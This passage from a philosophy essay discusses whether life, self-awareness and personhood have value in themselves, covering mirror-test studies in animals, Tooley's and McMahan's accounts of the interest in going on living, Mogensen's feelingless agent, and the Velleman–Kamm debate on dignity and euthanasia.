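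The view that life itself has a tiny value is harder to refute. If it is worth a thousandth of a unit a year, with a low enough cap on the total, merely being alive forever could not be better than a good life, and all but the most trivial suffering would outweigh the value of being alive. A self-aware being would then be a pro tanto good, but this would matter only when everything else was almost perfectly balanced. Ana, whose experiences total −3, would be better off not continuing.

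That leaves the default reading, on which suffering removes the value. Lee objects that the usual examples of this, such as pleasure at someone else's misfortune, are exceptions to a rule, whereas bad experiences are as typical of consciousness as good ones. This is a good objection if any surplus of bad over good is enough to remove the value. A defender could reply that only severe suffering removes it, and set the threshold at the average quality of the worst long life we are willing to accept. The short hell falls below that threshold, so it has none of this value. If we also set *n* at 50, the ceiling is about 125, so the good life, at just under 148, is comfortably better than the grey one.

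So the default reading can escape both halves of the dilemma, but only if value drops abruptly at some line, here by 74 units for a 73-year life. It is hard to see why the line should be exactly there, except that it gives the right answers. The line also doesn't help the mildly unhappy person of fifty, because with these numbers further years start to make her life worse when she is about twenty-eight.

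### What the argument leaves standing

The argument depends on Lee's assumption that we can measure the value of a life's contents and the value of life itself on one scale and add them. A follower of Moore would reject this simple addition but could reach the same totals as the default reading, as in Ana's case. They would then have to explain the same sharp line.

Lee also assumes that the value in question is value for the being whose life it is. He does not argue against the idea that a person has a worth that calls for respect, whether or not her life benefits her. He explicitly leaves open that every being with a life has moral status because its life can go well or badly. He also leaves open that there is a right to life, perhaps because we need life to have anything else. An opponent of euthanasia can still appeal to such a right, but if Lee is correct, she cannot claim that being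 alive is itself a benefit to the patient that we should weigh against his pain.

Joseph Raz (2001) had already defended a view of this kind in *The value of staying alive*. He holds that life is a precondition of good things and normally a conditional good, but not good intrinsically and unconditionally. The value of a person's life comes from her activities, relationships and experiences, so the value of staying alive depends on what her life would contain if she lived on, or perhaps on what it could reasonably be expected to contain. He calls this a version of Epicurus' view that death is nothing to us, although his argument does not assume that only sensations are good or bad.

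Raz and Nagel would agree about most actual deaths, because most people who die would otherwise have had more of what makes life good. They disagree about someone whose remaining years would contain experience but nothing else good or bad. Nagel thinks she would lose something by dying, because the experience itself would have been good for her, while Raz thinks she would lose only the condition for having good things, when none were coming. Being necessary for something valuable does not obviously make life valuable in itself, but it does make life worth protecting whenever there is a reasonable prospect of good things. A doctor who knows nothing else about an unconscious patient can usually assume that there is.

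## What self-awareness adds to the capacity to feel

The arguments about life and consciousness apply to a mouse as much as to a human. If experience itself is good, a mouse has some of that good, and if only pleasure and pain count, its pleasures and pains count too. Yet most people think a human's death is a far greater loss than a mouse's. A common explanation is that humans know they exist and expect to go on existing.

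Self-awareness could matter beyond the capacity to feel because it is valuable in itself. Something good would then be lost whenever a self-aware being died, however well or badly its life was going. Self-awareness could also matter indirectly, by giving a being a greater stake in its own future. The case for this second claim is much stronger, and the two claims have opposite implications for newborn babies.

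### Body, mind and time

In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) argues that every animal needs some sense of itself. Before a monkey jumps, it has to know whether the branch will bear its weight, and before it picks a fight, whether it is strong enough to win. This bodily self-awareness need not involve any thought about oneself, since the monkey only has to keep track of its own weight and strength as it moves.

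Awareness of one's own mental states is more demanding. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), the psychologist Gordon Gallup distinguishes having an experience from being aware of having it. A dog with toothache has an experience, while a man who notices his toothache and wonders whether he is making too much of it is also thinking about the experience. Gallup's other example, contemplating one's own death, also requires a sense of oneself as existing over time. A creature could notice its present pain without any idea that it existed yesterday or might exist tomorrow.

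In 1694, John Locke made self-awareness part of his definition of a person, which he described as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and in different places. The definition doesn't mention species, so a human being might not be a person and an animal might be one. The woman waiting for her scan result is a person in Locke's sense, but the monkey on the branch may not be.

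### What mirrors can show

Most of the experimental evidence about self-awareness in animals comes from mirror tests. Gallup put young wild-born chimpanzees, one at a time, in a small cage facing a full-length mirror for ten days. At first they bobbed, called and threatened as if they had met a stranger. After two or three days they began to use the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from between their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted an eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear with a red dye they couldn't smell or feel. Once the mirror was back, the chimpanzees touched the marks more than 25 times as often as they had without it.

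The sample was only four animals, according to Live Science's *Which animals can recognize themselves in the mirror?*, but the controls were good. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored their marks, as did three kinds of monkey after up to 21 days of exposure. Gallup later gave one macaque more than 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months, and it still showed no convincing sign of recognising itself.

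For decades the results suggested a gap between great apes and nearly all other animals. Then Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues tested the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. In *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (2022), they injected a brown mark resembling a parasite under the skin of the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. All 14 fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank when they had a mirror, and none did so without one. Including an earlier study, 17 of 18 wrasse have passed, compared with about 40% of 97 chimpanzees. This is probably because wrasse care about parasites while chimpanzees may not care about paint, rather than because wrasse are more self-aware. Six of the same fish also received blue and green marks and never scraped at those.

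De Waal was not convinced by the earlier study. Many fish scrape themselves as a fixed habit, and he suspected that the injection irritated the skin and that the fish scraped only because they both felt and saw a mark. ScienceAlert reports that Gallup thought the wrasse mistook the mark for a parasite on another fish. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications* (2019) answers that a wrasse bites a parasite it sees on another fish, so a deceived wrasse should have bitten the mirror. The later experiments answer both objections better. Kohda and colleagues put marked fish on either side of a glass barrier, so that each had a mark in its own throat and could see a brown mark on the other fish. None of the six scraped. The response seems to depend on the marked fish in view moving exactly as the observer does.

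The newest result, from *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025), is harder to interpret. Nine wrasse that had never seen a mirror were marked, and six tried to remove the mark within two hours, the fastest after about half an hour. Sogawa and colleagues infer that the fish had a sense of self before they met the mirror, because learning by association would have taken longer. But Gallup had found that chimpanzees with no mirror experience failed the test, and he took this as evidence that the experienced ones had learned to recognise themselves. Five of nine inexperienced fish scraped in the 2022 study, and Kohda and colleagues expected sceptics to conclude from this that scraping is not a sign of self-recognition.

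Even on the generous reading, a wrasse that passes the mirror test has only matched a reflection to its own body. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, found that such fish also form a mental image of their size, but described research on the level of animals' self-awareness as inconclusive so far. Neither result shows whether a wrasse has any idea of its own past or future, which Locke's definition requires. Failing the test doesn't show much either. A species that relies on smell may fail because the test is visual, and human children start to pass only at 18 to 24 months, according to Nautilus, long after they can feel pain and recognise their parents. If moral standing depended on passing, a wrasse that passed would rank above a one-year-old child.

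### Tooley's argument about the right to life

Michael Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, gives the best-known argument that a conception of oneself as lasting through time matters morally. It has four premises:

1. A being has a right to something only if it has experiences and is capable of wanting that thing. If it does want the thing, others have a prima facie duty not to deprive it of it.
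2. The right to life is a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences.
3. To want something is to want a certain proposition to be true, and no one can want this without having the concepts that the proposition involves.
4. The proposition that one continues to exist as a subject of experiences involves the concept of such a subject, and no one can want it to be true of herself without believing that she is one.

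It follows that a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a lasting subject of experiences and believes that it is one.

Tooley supports the link between rights and wants by pointing out that you don't violate my right to something if you destroy it at my request. For the second premise, he imagines a technology that gives an adult's brain entirely new beliefs, attitudes, character and apparent memories. The body goes on living, but we would say that someone has destroyed a person and violated that person's right to life.

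The conclusion also explains why people judge kittens differently from adult humans. Most people think killing an adult human is worse than torturing one for an hour. But many who would tolerate painlessly killing a newborn kitten would be appalled by torturing it for an hour. A kitten can want a sensation to stop without having any concept of itself, so it can have a right not to suffer without having a right to life.

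Some people clearly have a right to life even when they don't want to live. Tooley's examples include people who are temporarily depressed, asleep or in a temporary coma, or indoctrinated into sacrificing themselves. He therefore allows that we can violate someone's right to something if she *would* want it now were she not disturbed, unconscious or conditioned. She must still be capable of wanting it, as a sleeping person is, because she keeps her concepts while asleep.

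This amendment weakens the argument. The first premise was attractive because it connected rights with what someone actually wants. Once we also count what a sleeper would want if she were awake, we need a reason not to count what an infant would want if it had the concept of a self. Tooley can say that the sleeper already has the concept and the infant doesn't, but it is unclear why this difference should matter so much. Suppose an illness takes away a woman's concept of herself for a month, after which the concept will return with all her memories. Taken literally, Tooley's requirement implies that she has no right to life during that month, and few people would accept this.

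The fourth premise also leaves out wants that depend on survival but aren't about it. A dog waiting at the door wants its owner to come in. It may have no thought about its own existence, but killing it still prevents it from getting what it wants. This gives the dog some claim against being killed, even if weaker than a right to life.

Another objection is that an infant will acquire the concept in time. Tooley replies by imagining a chemical that, if injected into a kitten, would make it grow into a cat with a human mind. He thinks it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection and kill the kitten. He also thinks there is no moral difference between not starting such a process and stopping it, if the motive is the same and stopping takes little effort. He concludes that it would not be seriously wrong to kill an injected kitten before its mind developed, or to kill a human infant.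 Anyone who thinks that we owe more to a being that is already developing can reject the claim that stopping the process is morally the same as not starting it.

Even if the argument works, it doesn't establish whether self-aware beings are good. Tooley insists that a right to life does not come from the value of someone's life. He points out that the world might be better with fewer people, but that this would not entitle anyone to kill some of them. He also accepts that potential would be relevant if the question were about value. So an infant could lack a right to life and still be well worth preserving.

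### Persons and merely sentient beings

Peter Singer draws a similar line between persons and merely sentient beings without relying on rights. *The Ethical Status of Non-human Animals*, an online essay based on Singer's *Practical Ethics*, describes a person as a mind that understands that it exists and persists through time, an understanding that merely sentient beings lack.

Self-awareness makes no difference to how much a given pain matters. If a pig and a human being receive the same shallow cut and it hurts them equally, the two pains are equally bad. The human being may suffer more overall, because she worries about infection or resents the person who cut her, but these are additional bad experiences, and her self-awareness doesn't make any of them count for more.

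Killing is different. According to the essay, there is nothing wrong with killing a rabbit suddenly and painlessly out of sight of other rabbits, because it has no understanding of its continued existence. A person has plans and hopes for the future, and death defeats them. (This is also why Singer took seriously the idea that another animal might replace a merely sentient one.)

Demirli (2025), in *The Cost of Dying*, explains why the loss of plans is a loss for the person herself. If a novelist dies with a book half written and a friend finishes it, the book exists, but the novelist has still missed something. People want to carry out some projects themselves, and having someone else complete them doesn't make up for that. Only a being that can think of itself in the future can have such a project. Demirli still holds that life has only instrumental value, so it is possible to think that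 self-awareness does much to make death bad without thinking that a self-aware being's existence is good in itself.

The rabbit would have had more good days, though, and on the deprivation account, losing them is bad for it whether or not it could have looked forward to them. To explain why its death might still matter less than a person's, we need a reason to give those days less weight.

### Time-relative interests

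In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, Jeff McMahan starts from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. A surgeon divides a dying man's brain and transplants each half into the body of one of his identical triplet brothers, whose own brains have been destroyed. Either half alone would have been enough for the man to survive. After the operation there are two people, and he cannot be identical to both. Yet what happens to him seems about as good as survival. Parfit concludes that the relations that normally accompany identity, rather than identity itself, give us reason to care about our own futures.

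For McMahan, these relations are psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or keeping a belief, desire or character trait; overlapping chains of such connections; and the brain's continuing capacity for consciousness. Unlike identity, they come in degrees, so the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how great the good will be and how strongly her present self is related to the future self who will enjoy it.

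McMahan gives no formula, but the simplest is to multiply the value of the future by the strength of the connection to the person who will live it. Suppose a newborn baby has a future worth 60 and a connection of 0.1. Its interest in going on living is 60 × 0.1 = 6. An adult with a future worth 40 and a connection of 0.9 has an interest of 40 × 0.9 = 36. On McMahan's account, calculated this way, the adult's death is six times as bad for the one who dies, whereas comparing the futures alone would make the baby's death worse.

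This view fits the common belief that the death of a twenty-year-old is worse for the victim than the death of a fetus, though the fetus loses more years. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) points out that it also answers Don Marquis's argument that abortion is wrong because it deprives the fetus of a valuable future. An early embryo has no mind, so it has no connection to that future, and on this view the loss has no weight however valuable the future would have been.

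An injury before birth is a harder case. Suppose a pregnant woman knowingly harms her fetus, so that the resulting life is worth 1,000 rather than 1,300. The fetus has almost no present interest in the missing 300, but the injury still seems seriously wrong. McMahan used to explain the wrong by saying that the injury frustrates interests the child will have later. He now thinks this explanation often fails, because a child who grows up with spina bifida may have a different partner, children and work from those she would otherwise have had, and may reasonably prefer the life that contains the people she loves. He concludes that the wrong must resemble that of having a worse-off child when one could have had a different, better-off child. On this view, some important reasons for caring about a life do not come from the interests of the individual who lives it.

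In McMahan's account, self-awareness is one of several things that can connect a being to its later self. A dog that keeps its attachments, habits and memories for years has strong connections of this kind, even if it never thinks of itself as existing over time. Self-awareness adds more, because a person who makes a plan and later carries it out connects two parts of her life that would otherwise have had little to do with each other. But because strong connections don't require self-awareness, the account supports protecting many animals that would fail Tooley's test.

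### A stronger stake is not a separate good

McMahan's account does not imply that self-awareness is good in itself. A greater stake in the future is a reason to go on living only when that future is good. If a person's future would be neutral and her connection to it is 0.9, her interest in it is 0 × 0.9, or zero, however well she understands that it is hers. If the future is worth −3, as Ana's is, a connection of 0.9 gives an interest of −2.7, while a less self-aware being with a connection of 0.1 would have an interest of only −0.3.

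If self-awareness had value of its own, Ana's would count in favour of preserving her even though her future is bad. We can isolate this value by comparing two minds that each watch a grey field for an hour, feeling neither pleasure nor pain, where only one knows that it is watching. It is hard to see why the self-aware mind's hour would be better. A mind that understands itself may be more remarkable, but, as with light, being remarkable doesn't make it intrinsically good.

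Andrew Lee's method of adding pain is no more encouraging. If both minds have the same migraine, knowing "I am the one in pain" does not seem to compensate for any of it. In ordinary life such knowledge usually makes things worse, since a patient who knows the pain will last until Thursday can dread the days until then. Dread is a further bad feeling, so this doesn't count against the value of self-awareness itself, but it does make that value hard to detect.

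McMahan himself gives the best reason to suspect that something besides interests is involved. A patient who will die tomorrow whatever happens, and who will spend the day until then lying in bed, has only a tiny interest in that day, yet killing him against his will would be seriously wrong. McMahan argues that this is because killing him fails to respect him as an autonomous person, an idea rooted in Kant's account of the worth of persons. Autonomy depends on self-awareness, since no one can govern her own life without some conception of it. But respect for his autonomy gives others a reason not to kill him without implying that the world is better for containing him.

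### Infants, sleepers, amnesia and animals

The interests can be compared across different beings with some invented figures.

| Being | Value of future | Connection | Interest in going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | 60 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Adult, awake or asleep | 40 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Adult who can form no new memories | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Adult just before total loss of memory and character | 40 | 0.05 | 2 |
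| Animal that lives in the present | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |

A newborn is not yet self-aware, but its death prevents perhaps eighty years of self-awareness, while the death of a forty-year-old prevents only forty. If self-awareness is valuable in itself, the newborn's death is therefore the greater loss, but on McMahan's account it is a much smaller one. Tooley goes further. He thinks a newborn has no more concept of itself than a kitten does, and he suggests permitting infanticide for some fixed period, such as the first week. Most people reject this conclusion with more confidence than they have in any of his premises. To explain why infanticide is wrong, they might appeal to the infant's sentience, its parents' love or its future, but none of these is a form of self-awareness that the infant has now.

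Sleep raises the question of whether the good is the exercise of self-awareness or only the capacity for it. If the capacity is enough, a person who slept dreamlessly for twenty years and then died would have had twenty years of the good, which Nagel's example of the long coma suggests is hard to accept. If only the exercise counts, a sleeper has none of the good while she sleeps, but she will have it again when she wakes, and that is reason enough to preserve her. Sleep poses little difficulty for Tooley or McMahan, because the sleeper keeps her concepts and psychological connections.

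Amnesia shows that a self-aware person can have a weaker psychological connection to his future than most people have. A man who can form no new memories will never recall today, but he may still think of himself as lasting through time. Tooley would give him a full right to life, and if self-awareness is good in itself, he has as much of that good as anyone. On McMahan's account he has a smaller stake in his future, though his character, older memories and affections still connect him to it. By contrast, a man who has lost his past but forms new memories normally is strongly connected to his future, so his interest in it may be as great as anyone's.

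McMahan imagines a process that will erase all his memories, beliefs, desires and character while his brain stays conscious. He thinks it would be rational to fear torture that would follow immediately, but that he would have little or no reason to look forward to a pleasant afternoon many years later. Psychological connection to one's future self therefore seems to matter less for suffering than for benefits, and McMahan makes a similar point about our moral reasons.

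This asymmetry has an awkward consequence for animals that live in the present. Suppose such an animal has 60 units of pleasure and 20 of pain ahead, and a connection of 0.1 to its future. Continuing to live is worth 6 − 2 = 4 if we discount both, but 6 − 20 = −14 if we discount only the pleasure. In the second case, we seem to have a reason to kill an animal whose life will be mostly pleasant. McMahan can avoid this because he also accepts reasons to make the world better that don't depend on anyone's interests, and the 60 units of pleasure could count in full toward these. But then the animal's lack of self-awareness makes much less difference to how much reason we have to preserve it.

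We also don't know which animals live only in the present. The online essay assumes that rabbits do. Tooley thought that animals without language might have a concept of themselves, and that we might turn out to have been "murdering innocent persons". Tom Regan partly avoided the question by protecting every "subject-of-a-life", a category that includes many animals that can't reflect on themselves.

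### A being that feels nothing

The opposite case is a being that understands itself and governs its own life but feels nothing. This could mean that its experiences are never pleasant or unpleasant, as with the Vulcans, or that it has no experiences at all, as with a zombie. In *Once More, Without Feeling* (2025), Andreas Mogensen argues with some confidence that the first kind of being has moral standing, but he is much more tentative about the second.

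Mogensen's example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what she has reason to do, reaches reasonably accurate judgements about it and acts on them. She knows the relevant facts, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen takes this to be enough for autonomy. But she has no emotions or moods, and no sensation is ever pleasant or painful to her.

Mogensen thinks nothing can be good or bad *for* Artemis, because what benefits someone has to resonate with her in some way, and nothing resonates with Artemis. Hedonists will agree, and so will many people who think welfare consists in getting what one wants, provided wanting involves feeling. Mogensen argues that Artemis could still have motives without feelings. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, although he gets no pleasure from it and sees no good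 in it. The urge doesn't make his behaviour intelligible, but a belief that something good would come of it could, and Artemis can have such beliefs.

The argument is weakest on knowledge. Many philosophers think that understanding the world is good for us whether or not we enjoy it, and Artemis seems able to understand a great deal. Mogensen answers that she might have only degrees of confidence and no outright beliefs, and so might not count as knowing anything. This seems strained, since a physicist who is 99% confident in a well-supported theory still understands a lot of physics. But if understanding is good for Artemis, the case for her moral standing is stronger, because she then has interests as well as autonomy.

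Mogensen's first argument that we can wrong Artemis starts from the respect we owe one another's choices. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even for her own good, whether she avoids meat for her health or for moral reasons. So we have reason to respect her choices beyond promoting her welfare or letting her pursue her own idea of it. If respect doesn't depend on welfare, there is no obvious reason to withhold it from a being that has no welfare.

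Mogensen also asks whether we could destroy any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy berry. David Chalmers finds the corresponding claim about Vulcans monstrous, and Mogensen is inclined to agree. Chalmers thinks Vulcans have moral standing because they are conscious. Mogensen doubts this because of a simpler creature, an animal fixed to the sea bed whose only experience is a low, muffled, neutral tone. It is conscious, but it seems to matter hardly any more than an unconscious organism growing beside it. Unlike the sea creature, the Vulcan can direct its own life. That takes more than self-recognition, so the argument doesn't support giving moral standing to a being that can merely identify its own reflection.

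If Artemis had no experiences at all, one could say that Artemis's autonomy would not confer moral standing, because autonomy does so only for conscious beings. Mogensen worries that this view resembles a prejudice, because the same interference with the same choices would matter morally for a conscious agent but not for an unconscious one. But it is a prejudice only if consciousness is irrelevant, and the zombie cases in the previous section suggest that many people think nothing matters to a being without consciousness. Chalmers thinks it is at least reasonable to hold that we could kill any number of zombies for a small benefit to conscious beings.

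An unconscious Artemis may also be impossible. According to global workspace theories, a mental state is conscious when its content is available to all of the mind's specialised systems, and an agent may need this availability to act on a single, coherent view of its reasons. Higher-order theories instead define a conscious state as one that the mind represents, and an agent may need such representations to step back from its desires and assess them. If either kind of theory is true, the kind of self-awareness that autonomy requires might also make an agent conscious. Mogensen admits that this is uncertain, since the higher-order thoughts an agent needs may not be the kind that produces experience.

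He is more persuaded by an argument about rationality. Patients with blindsight can guess reliably about objects in a part of their visual field where they see nothing, yet they don't seem justified in believing that the objects are there. Perhaps perception justifies beliefs only through experience. If so, an unconscious being could hardly form rational beliefs about its surroundings. But a patient who had checked thousands of her guesses would have good evidence for trusting the next one, and an unconscious agent might be able to rely on a track record in the same way.

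Mogensen has artificial systems partly in mind. He thinks engineers might soon build conscious systems that reason and plan but cannot feel pleasure or pain, perhaps because they have no bodies.

Respecting the autonomy of such beings would not require us to treat them like beings with welfare. Someone who asks for money for food or medicine has a claim on us that she wouldn't have if she wanted it for her church, even if the church mattered more to her. Since nothing is good for Artemis, her main claim is that others let her run her own life. Killing her against her will would wrong her. But if she calmly decided to stop existing, respect for her autonomy would give us no reason to preserve her or to create another being like her.

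## The worth of a person and what is good for that person

In McMahan's example, a patient who will die tomorrow would gain almost nothing from one more day in bed, yet killing him against his will would be seriously wrong. One explanation is that the patient has a worth apart from any benefit to him or anyone else. If so, a self-aware being could be valuable even when continuing to live would do it no good.

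This idea comes largely from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished *price* from *dignity* in 1785. A thing has a price if something else could replace it without loss, as one good coat can replace another. Dignity is a worth above any price, so nothing would be a fair exchange for it. Kant thought that persons have dignity because of their rational nature, roughly their capacity to choose ends and act for reasons. He concluded that we must always treat humanity, in ourselves and others, as an end and never merely as a means. Linda Zagzebski notes in *The Uniqueness of Persons* that being infinitely valuable is not the same as being irreplaceable. A world with life might be infinitely better than one without it, even if any organism could be replaced by a similar one without loss.

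### Velleman's argument

David Velleman reaches a Kantian conclusion from a claim about welfare that many non-Kantians could accept. In *A Right of Self-Termination?* (1999), he recalls that when he was starting a year of chemotherapy, he heard another philosopher defend smoking. The philosopher said he got more from smoking than he would lose by dying early. Velleman felt insulted, although the man was talking only about his own life. He later decided that the smoker had treated himself as something whose loss could be made up for by enough pleasure, and that if this were true of the smoker, it would be true of everyone.

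We can set out his argument like this:

1. What is good for a person is what it makes sense to want for her sake, that is, out of concern for her.
2. So her good is worth caring about only if she is worth caring about.
3. Her good is worth caring about, so she is too. She has worth.
4. If her worth were a benefit to someone, it would matter only if that person mattered, and the same question would arise about him. So her worth is not a benefit to anyone.
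5. A value cannot be weighed against another value on which it depends.
6. So what is good for her cannot be weighed against her worth.
7. To end her life solely to gain benefits for her, or to spare her harms, is to exchange her for those benefits, which treats the two as comparable.
8. So it is wrong to end her life solely for that reason.

The first premise is Stephen Darwall's analysis of a person's good, on which something is good for a person if anyone who cares about her should want it for her sake. A mother who rationally goes hungry so that her child can eat wants the food for the child's sake, so on this analysis she need not be pursuing her own good. If her good were simply whatever it is rational for her to care about, she would be pursuing it by definition.

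His analysis also fits a familiar feature of self-hatred. Someone who has done something shameful may stop caring whether her life goes well. She still knows that rest and company would be good for her, but she no longer thinks she deserves anyone's concern, including her own. Velleman describes this as losing the sense of having value in oneself.

Even if the first three steps work, they establish less than Kant wanted, because they apply to anything whose welfare is worth caring about, whether or not it is rational or self-aware. In a reply to his critic Frances Kamm, Velleman accepts this for cats, whose interests would have no claim on our concern unless the cats themselves did. He thinks persons have a further value because of their rational nature, but the argument from welfare doesn't show this. He admits in a footnote that he makes a leap in equating the value we appreciate in caring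 about someone with the value we appreciate in respecting her. The argument also starts from the importance of a being's good, so it can't establish the worth of a being like Mogensen's Artemis if nothing is good or bad for her.

### Does a person's good matter only because she does?

Friderik Klampfer rejects the second step. In *Suicide, Euthanasia and Human Dignity* (2001), he argues that pain is bad because of how it feels, not because of whose it is. We don't seem to need a fact about someone's worth to explain why it would be good for her toothache to stop.

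Velleman could answer that the feeling explains why the toothache is bad for her, while her worth explains why that matters. To see whether these are separate, we need a case where something is good for a being but doesn't matter. A weed is a better test than pain, because any creature that can feel pain seems to matter at least a little. Water is good for a weed, but most people would see no reason to water it. Velleman's simple explanation is that the weed has no worth.

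In *Explaining the Value of Human Beings*, Nandi Theunissen (2023) disagrees about how such explanations work. She accepts that a means is valuable only if its end is. Spreading false stories about an election may help a racist movement, but that gives no one a reason to do it. She thinks Velleman is wrong to extend this pattern from means to everything that is good for us. If looking closely at a painting enlarges someone's imagination and understanding, she argues, that already explains why looking at it is valuable, and we don't have to add that the viewer has worth. She is also willing to accept that the good of any living thing is relevant to what we do, so she would presumably say that the weed's need for water gives us at least a slight reason to water it. Readers who find that hard to believe have a reason to prefer Velleman's second step.

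Theunissen still thinks that people have value, but she explains it differently. In her view, everything valuable, including people, is valuable because it does or could benefit something. She says people are valuable because they can be good for *themselves*. If their value came from benefiting one another, it would depend on their role in other people's lives. People can take up lasting aims, such as raising a family or studying philosophy, and organise their lives around them. Pursuing worthwhile aims in the right way is a large part of living well, which is good for the person who does it. So the capacity to have such aims is valuable because using it benefits the person who has it.

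One objection is that if a person is valuable because she is good for herself, her value gives other people no reason to care about her. Theunissen replies that some goods give everyone reasons, even though they benefit only one person. Thomas Nagel thinks that anyone has a reason to want a stranger's pain to stop, but that a person's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro gives reasons only to her. Theunissen thinks that others can recognise the climb as a human good, since it takes skill, trust and knowledge of the mountain. She concludes that we have reason to protect other people's capacity to live well and to help them use it.

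Her account also has to deal with people with cruel aims. If tormenting others could be part of living well, the capacity to do so would help make the tormentor valuable. Theunissen replies that acting well towards others is part of a good life. Her example is a friend who gets in touch only when he needs something. We wish he took a real interest in other people, partly because he is missing the pleasure of friendship. This is convincing about friendship, but it is less clear that every successful bully is missing something that would make his life better. Theunissen can at least say that people who value the wrong things keep their capacity to value better ones.

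The two accounts often agree in practice. On Velleman's view, a castaway in constant pain keeps his worth as long as he remains a person. Theunissen can say the same, because she allows that bad circumstances can spoil a person's life without reducing that person's worth. The accounts differ more clearly about Artemis. If nothing can be good for her, she can't be good for herself, so she has no value on Theunissen's account. On Kant's view, her rational nature would be enough to give her value.

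### Can suffering outweigh a person's worth?

Frances Kamm (1997), in *A Right to Choose Death?*, accepts that being a person has worth even when someone's life no longer benefits them. She thinks it can be right to go on living even when the pain in a life outweighs all its goods other than rational agency. But she thinks that if unbearable pain takes over someone's whole life, it may overshadow even the very great value of being a person. She compares being a person to an honour, which someone may decline in extreme conditions.

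On this view, a person's worth is like a very large pro tanto good. If being a person adds 15 units, then Ana, whose experiences total −3, has an overall total of 12, and Bo, whose experiences total −20, has an overall total of −5. Kamm doesn't use numbers, but she thinks something bad enough can outweigh a person's worth.

Velleman thinks she has misunderstood the kind of value involved. A person can decline an honour because it belongs to her, but her worth is not a benefit that she can give up. In his reply he adds that Kantians value persons in a special way rather than to a special degree. Giving a person's worth a large number in the sum would therefore be as mistaken as giving it a small one.

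He explains Kamm's case without any weighing. Pain that fills a person's whole attention leaves her unable to choose any aim except relief. It has already damaged her rational agency, so the irreversible loss of her dignity, rather than the pain itself, may justify ending her life. He compares ending her life to burning a tattered flag, which people do out of respect so that it doesn't deteriorate further.

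So Velleman and Kamm may agree about a patient in unbearable pain. A better test is a patient whose severe pain keeps returning but who thinks clearly between episodes. Klampfer describes a young man with a rare digestive disease who was about to have his 300th operation and still enjoyed sport in his few periods of relief. Klampfer thinks a Kantian couldn't justify ending this man's life at his request, because he is still a rational agent. Klampfer himself thinks severe pain can be a sufficient reason to do so, although he says he might limit this to patients who are close to death anyway.

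On Velleman's account, the case for ending a patient's life grows stronger as her rational agency deteriorates, but she also becomes less able to consent to it. Velleman accepts this and describes such patients as in the twilight of their autonomy. He doesn't say when the justification becomes strong enough or when the patient's capacity to choose becomes too weak, and a doctor who wanted to follow his account would need to know both.

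David Hershenov, in *Death, Dignity and Degradation*, questions whether losing one's reason is an affront to dignity. Newborns can't reason, yet nobody calls them undignified. He thinks "undignified" applies to people who could respond properly to their own or others' value and don't, such as an adult who misbehaves at a funeral. It doesn't apply to an old man with dementia, and nobody should want him to feel ashamed. Hershenov also argues that degrading something means treating it as less valuable than it is, so if illness has destroyed the capacity that gave a person her dignity, that value is no longer there to degrade.

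Velleman can partly answer the last point with the example of the flag, because people think a worn-out flag still calls for respect. But respecting what something used to be doesn't always require destroying it. We can respect the teacher that a man with dementia once was by keeping him comfortable and speaking to him kindly. Given Hershenov's comparison with newborns, it is hard to see why the man's dementia itself should count in favour of ending his life.

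### Ending a life for the person's own sake

If we care about someone's welfare because she matters, it is unclear why her mattering would forbid us to act for her welfare. In *Suicide and the End of Persons* (2006), Richard Chappell argues that you can't sacrifice a person by benefiting her. If her life as a whole would go better by ending sooner, ending it gives up further life for her sake rather than giving up the person for something else. He thinks it makes no sense to want someone's life to go worse for her own sake.

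Velleman's argument seems strongest when the person is mistaken about her own welfare. In a talk that Chappell discusses, Velleman considered a widow who no longer cares about anything and is thinking of ending her life. Velleman said she ought to want to find new aims, as anyone who loved her would want her to. Chappell agrees, but thinks the reason is that she would be better off living through her grief and finding new meaning. Her welfare is enough to explain why she should go on, so the case is not evidence for a worth that overrides welfare.

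Velleman compares a person to an end and her good to the means to it. He argues that it makes no sense to destroy an end for the sake of the means. If you want money only to build a house, you can't sensibly burn the house down to save money on its upkeep. Klampfer reports and endorses Kamm's reply that the comparison fails because a house is something we bring about, and to value such an end is to value its existence. A person is not an end of that kind, so what is good for her can take priority over her continued existence without taking priority over her worth.

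This reply is strong because Velleman himself says the two are different. He writes that respecting people "is not necessarily a matter of keeping them in existence" and that their value doesn't oblige us to increase their number. He objects to treating a person as something to trade for benefits, which is why the seventh step is so important. Kamm answers that we sometimes exchange priceless things without insulting them, as when someone sells a great painting to buy food. Velleman replies that the painting survives the sale, so a closer comparison would be burning it for lack of kindling.

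But the person who burns the painting does so for his own benefit, not the painting's, while a patient who wants her suffering to end wants this for her own sake. Klampfer adds that she is comparing a shorter life with less pain to a longer life with more, and that preferring one of them doesn't put a price on herself. Velleman would say that we still need to know her reasons, and not just her preferences, to see how she values herself. Someone who thinks of his body and his life as a machine for producing pleasure may be putting a price on himself, but a dying woman who wants her last weeks to be bearable because she cares about herself isn't obviously doing so.

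Accepting that a person has worth doesn't commit anyone to prolonging her life. That would require a further premise, that the proper response to a person's worth is always to keep her in existence. Velleman rejects this premise. The seventh step of his argument supports only a ban on ending a life for a particular reason. Someone who rejects both the premise and the ban can hold that a patient has the same worth as anyone else and still agree to stop a burdensome treatment for her sake. The patient's worth would also be a reason to take great care that the decision was really hers and that no better way of helping her had been overlooked.

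### Why the neutrality of life is a separate matter

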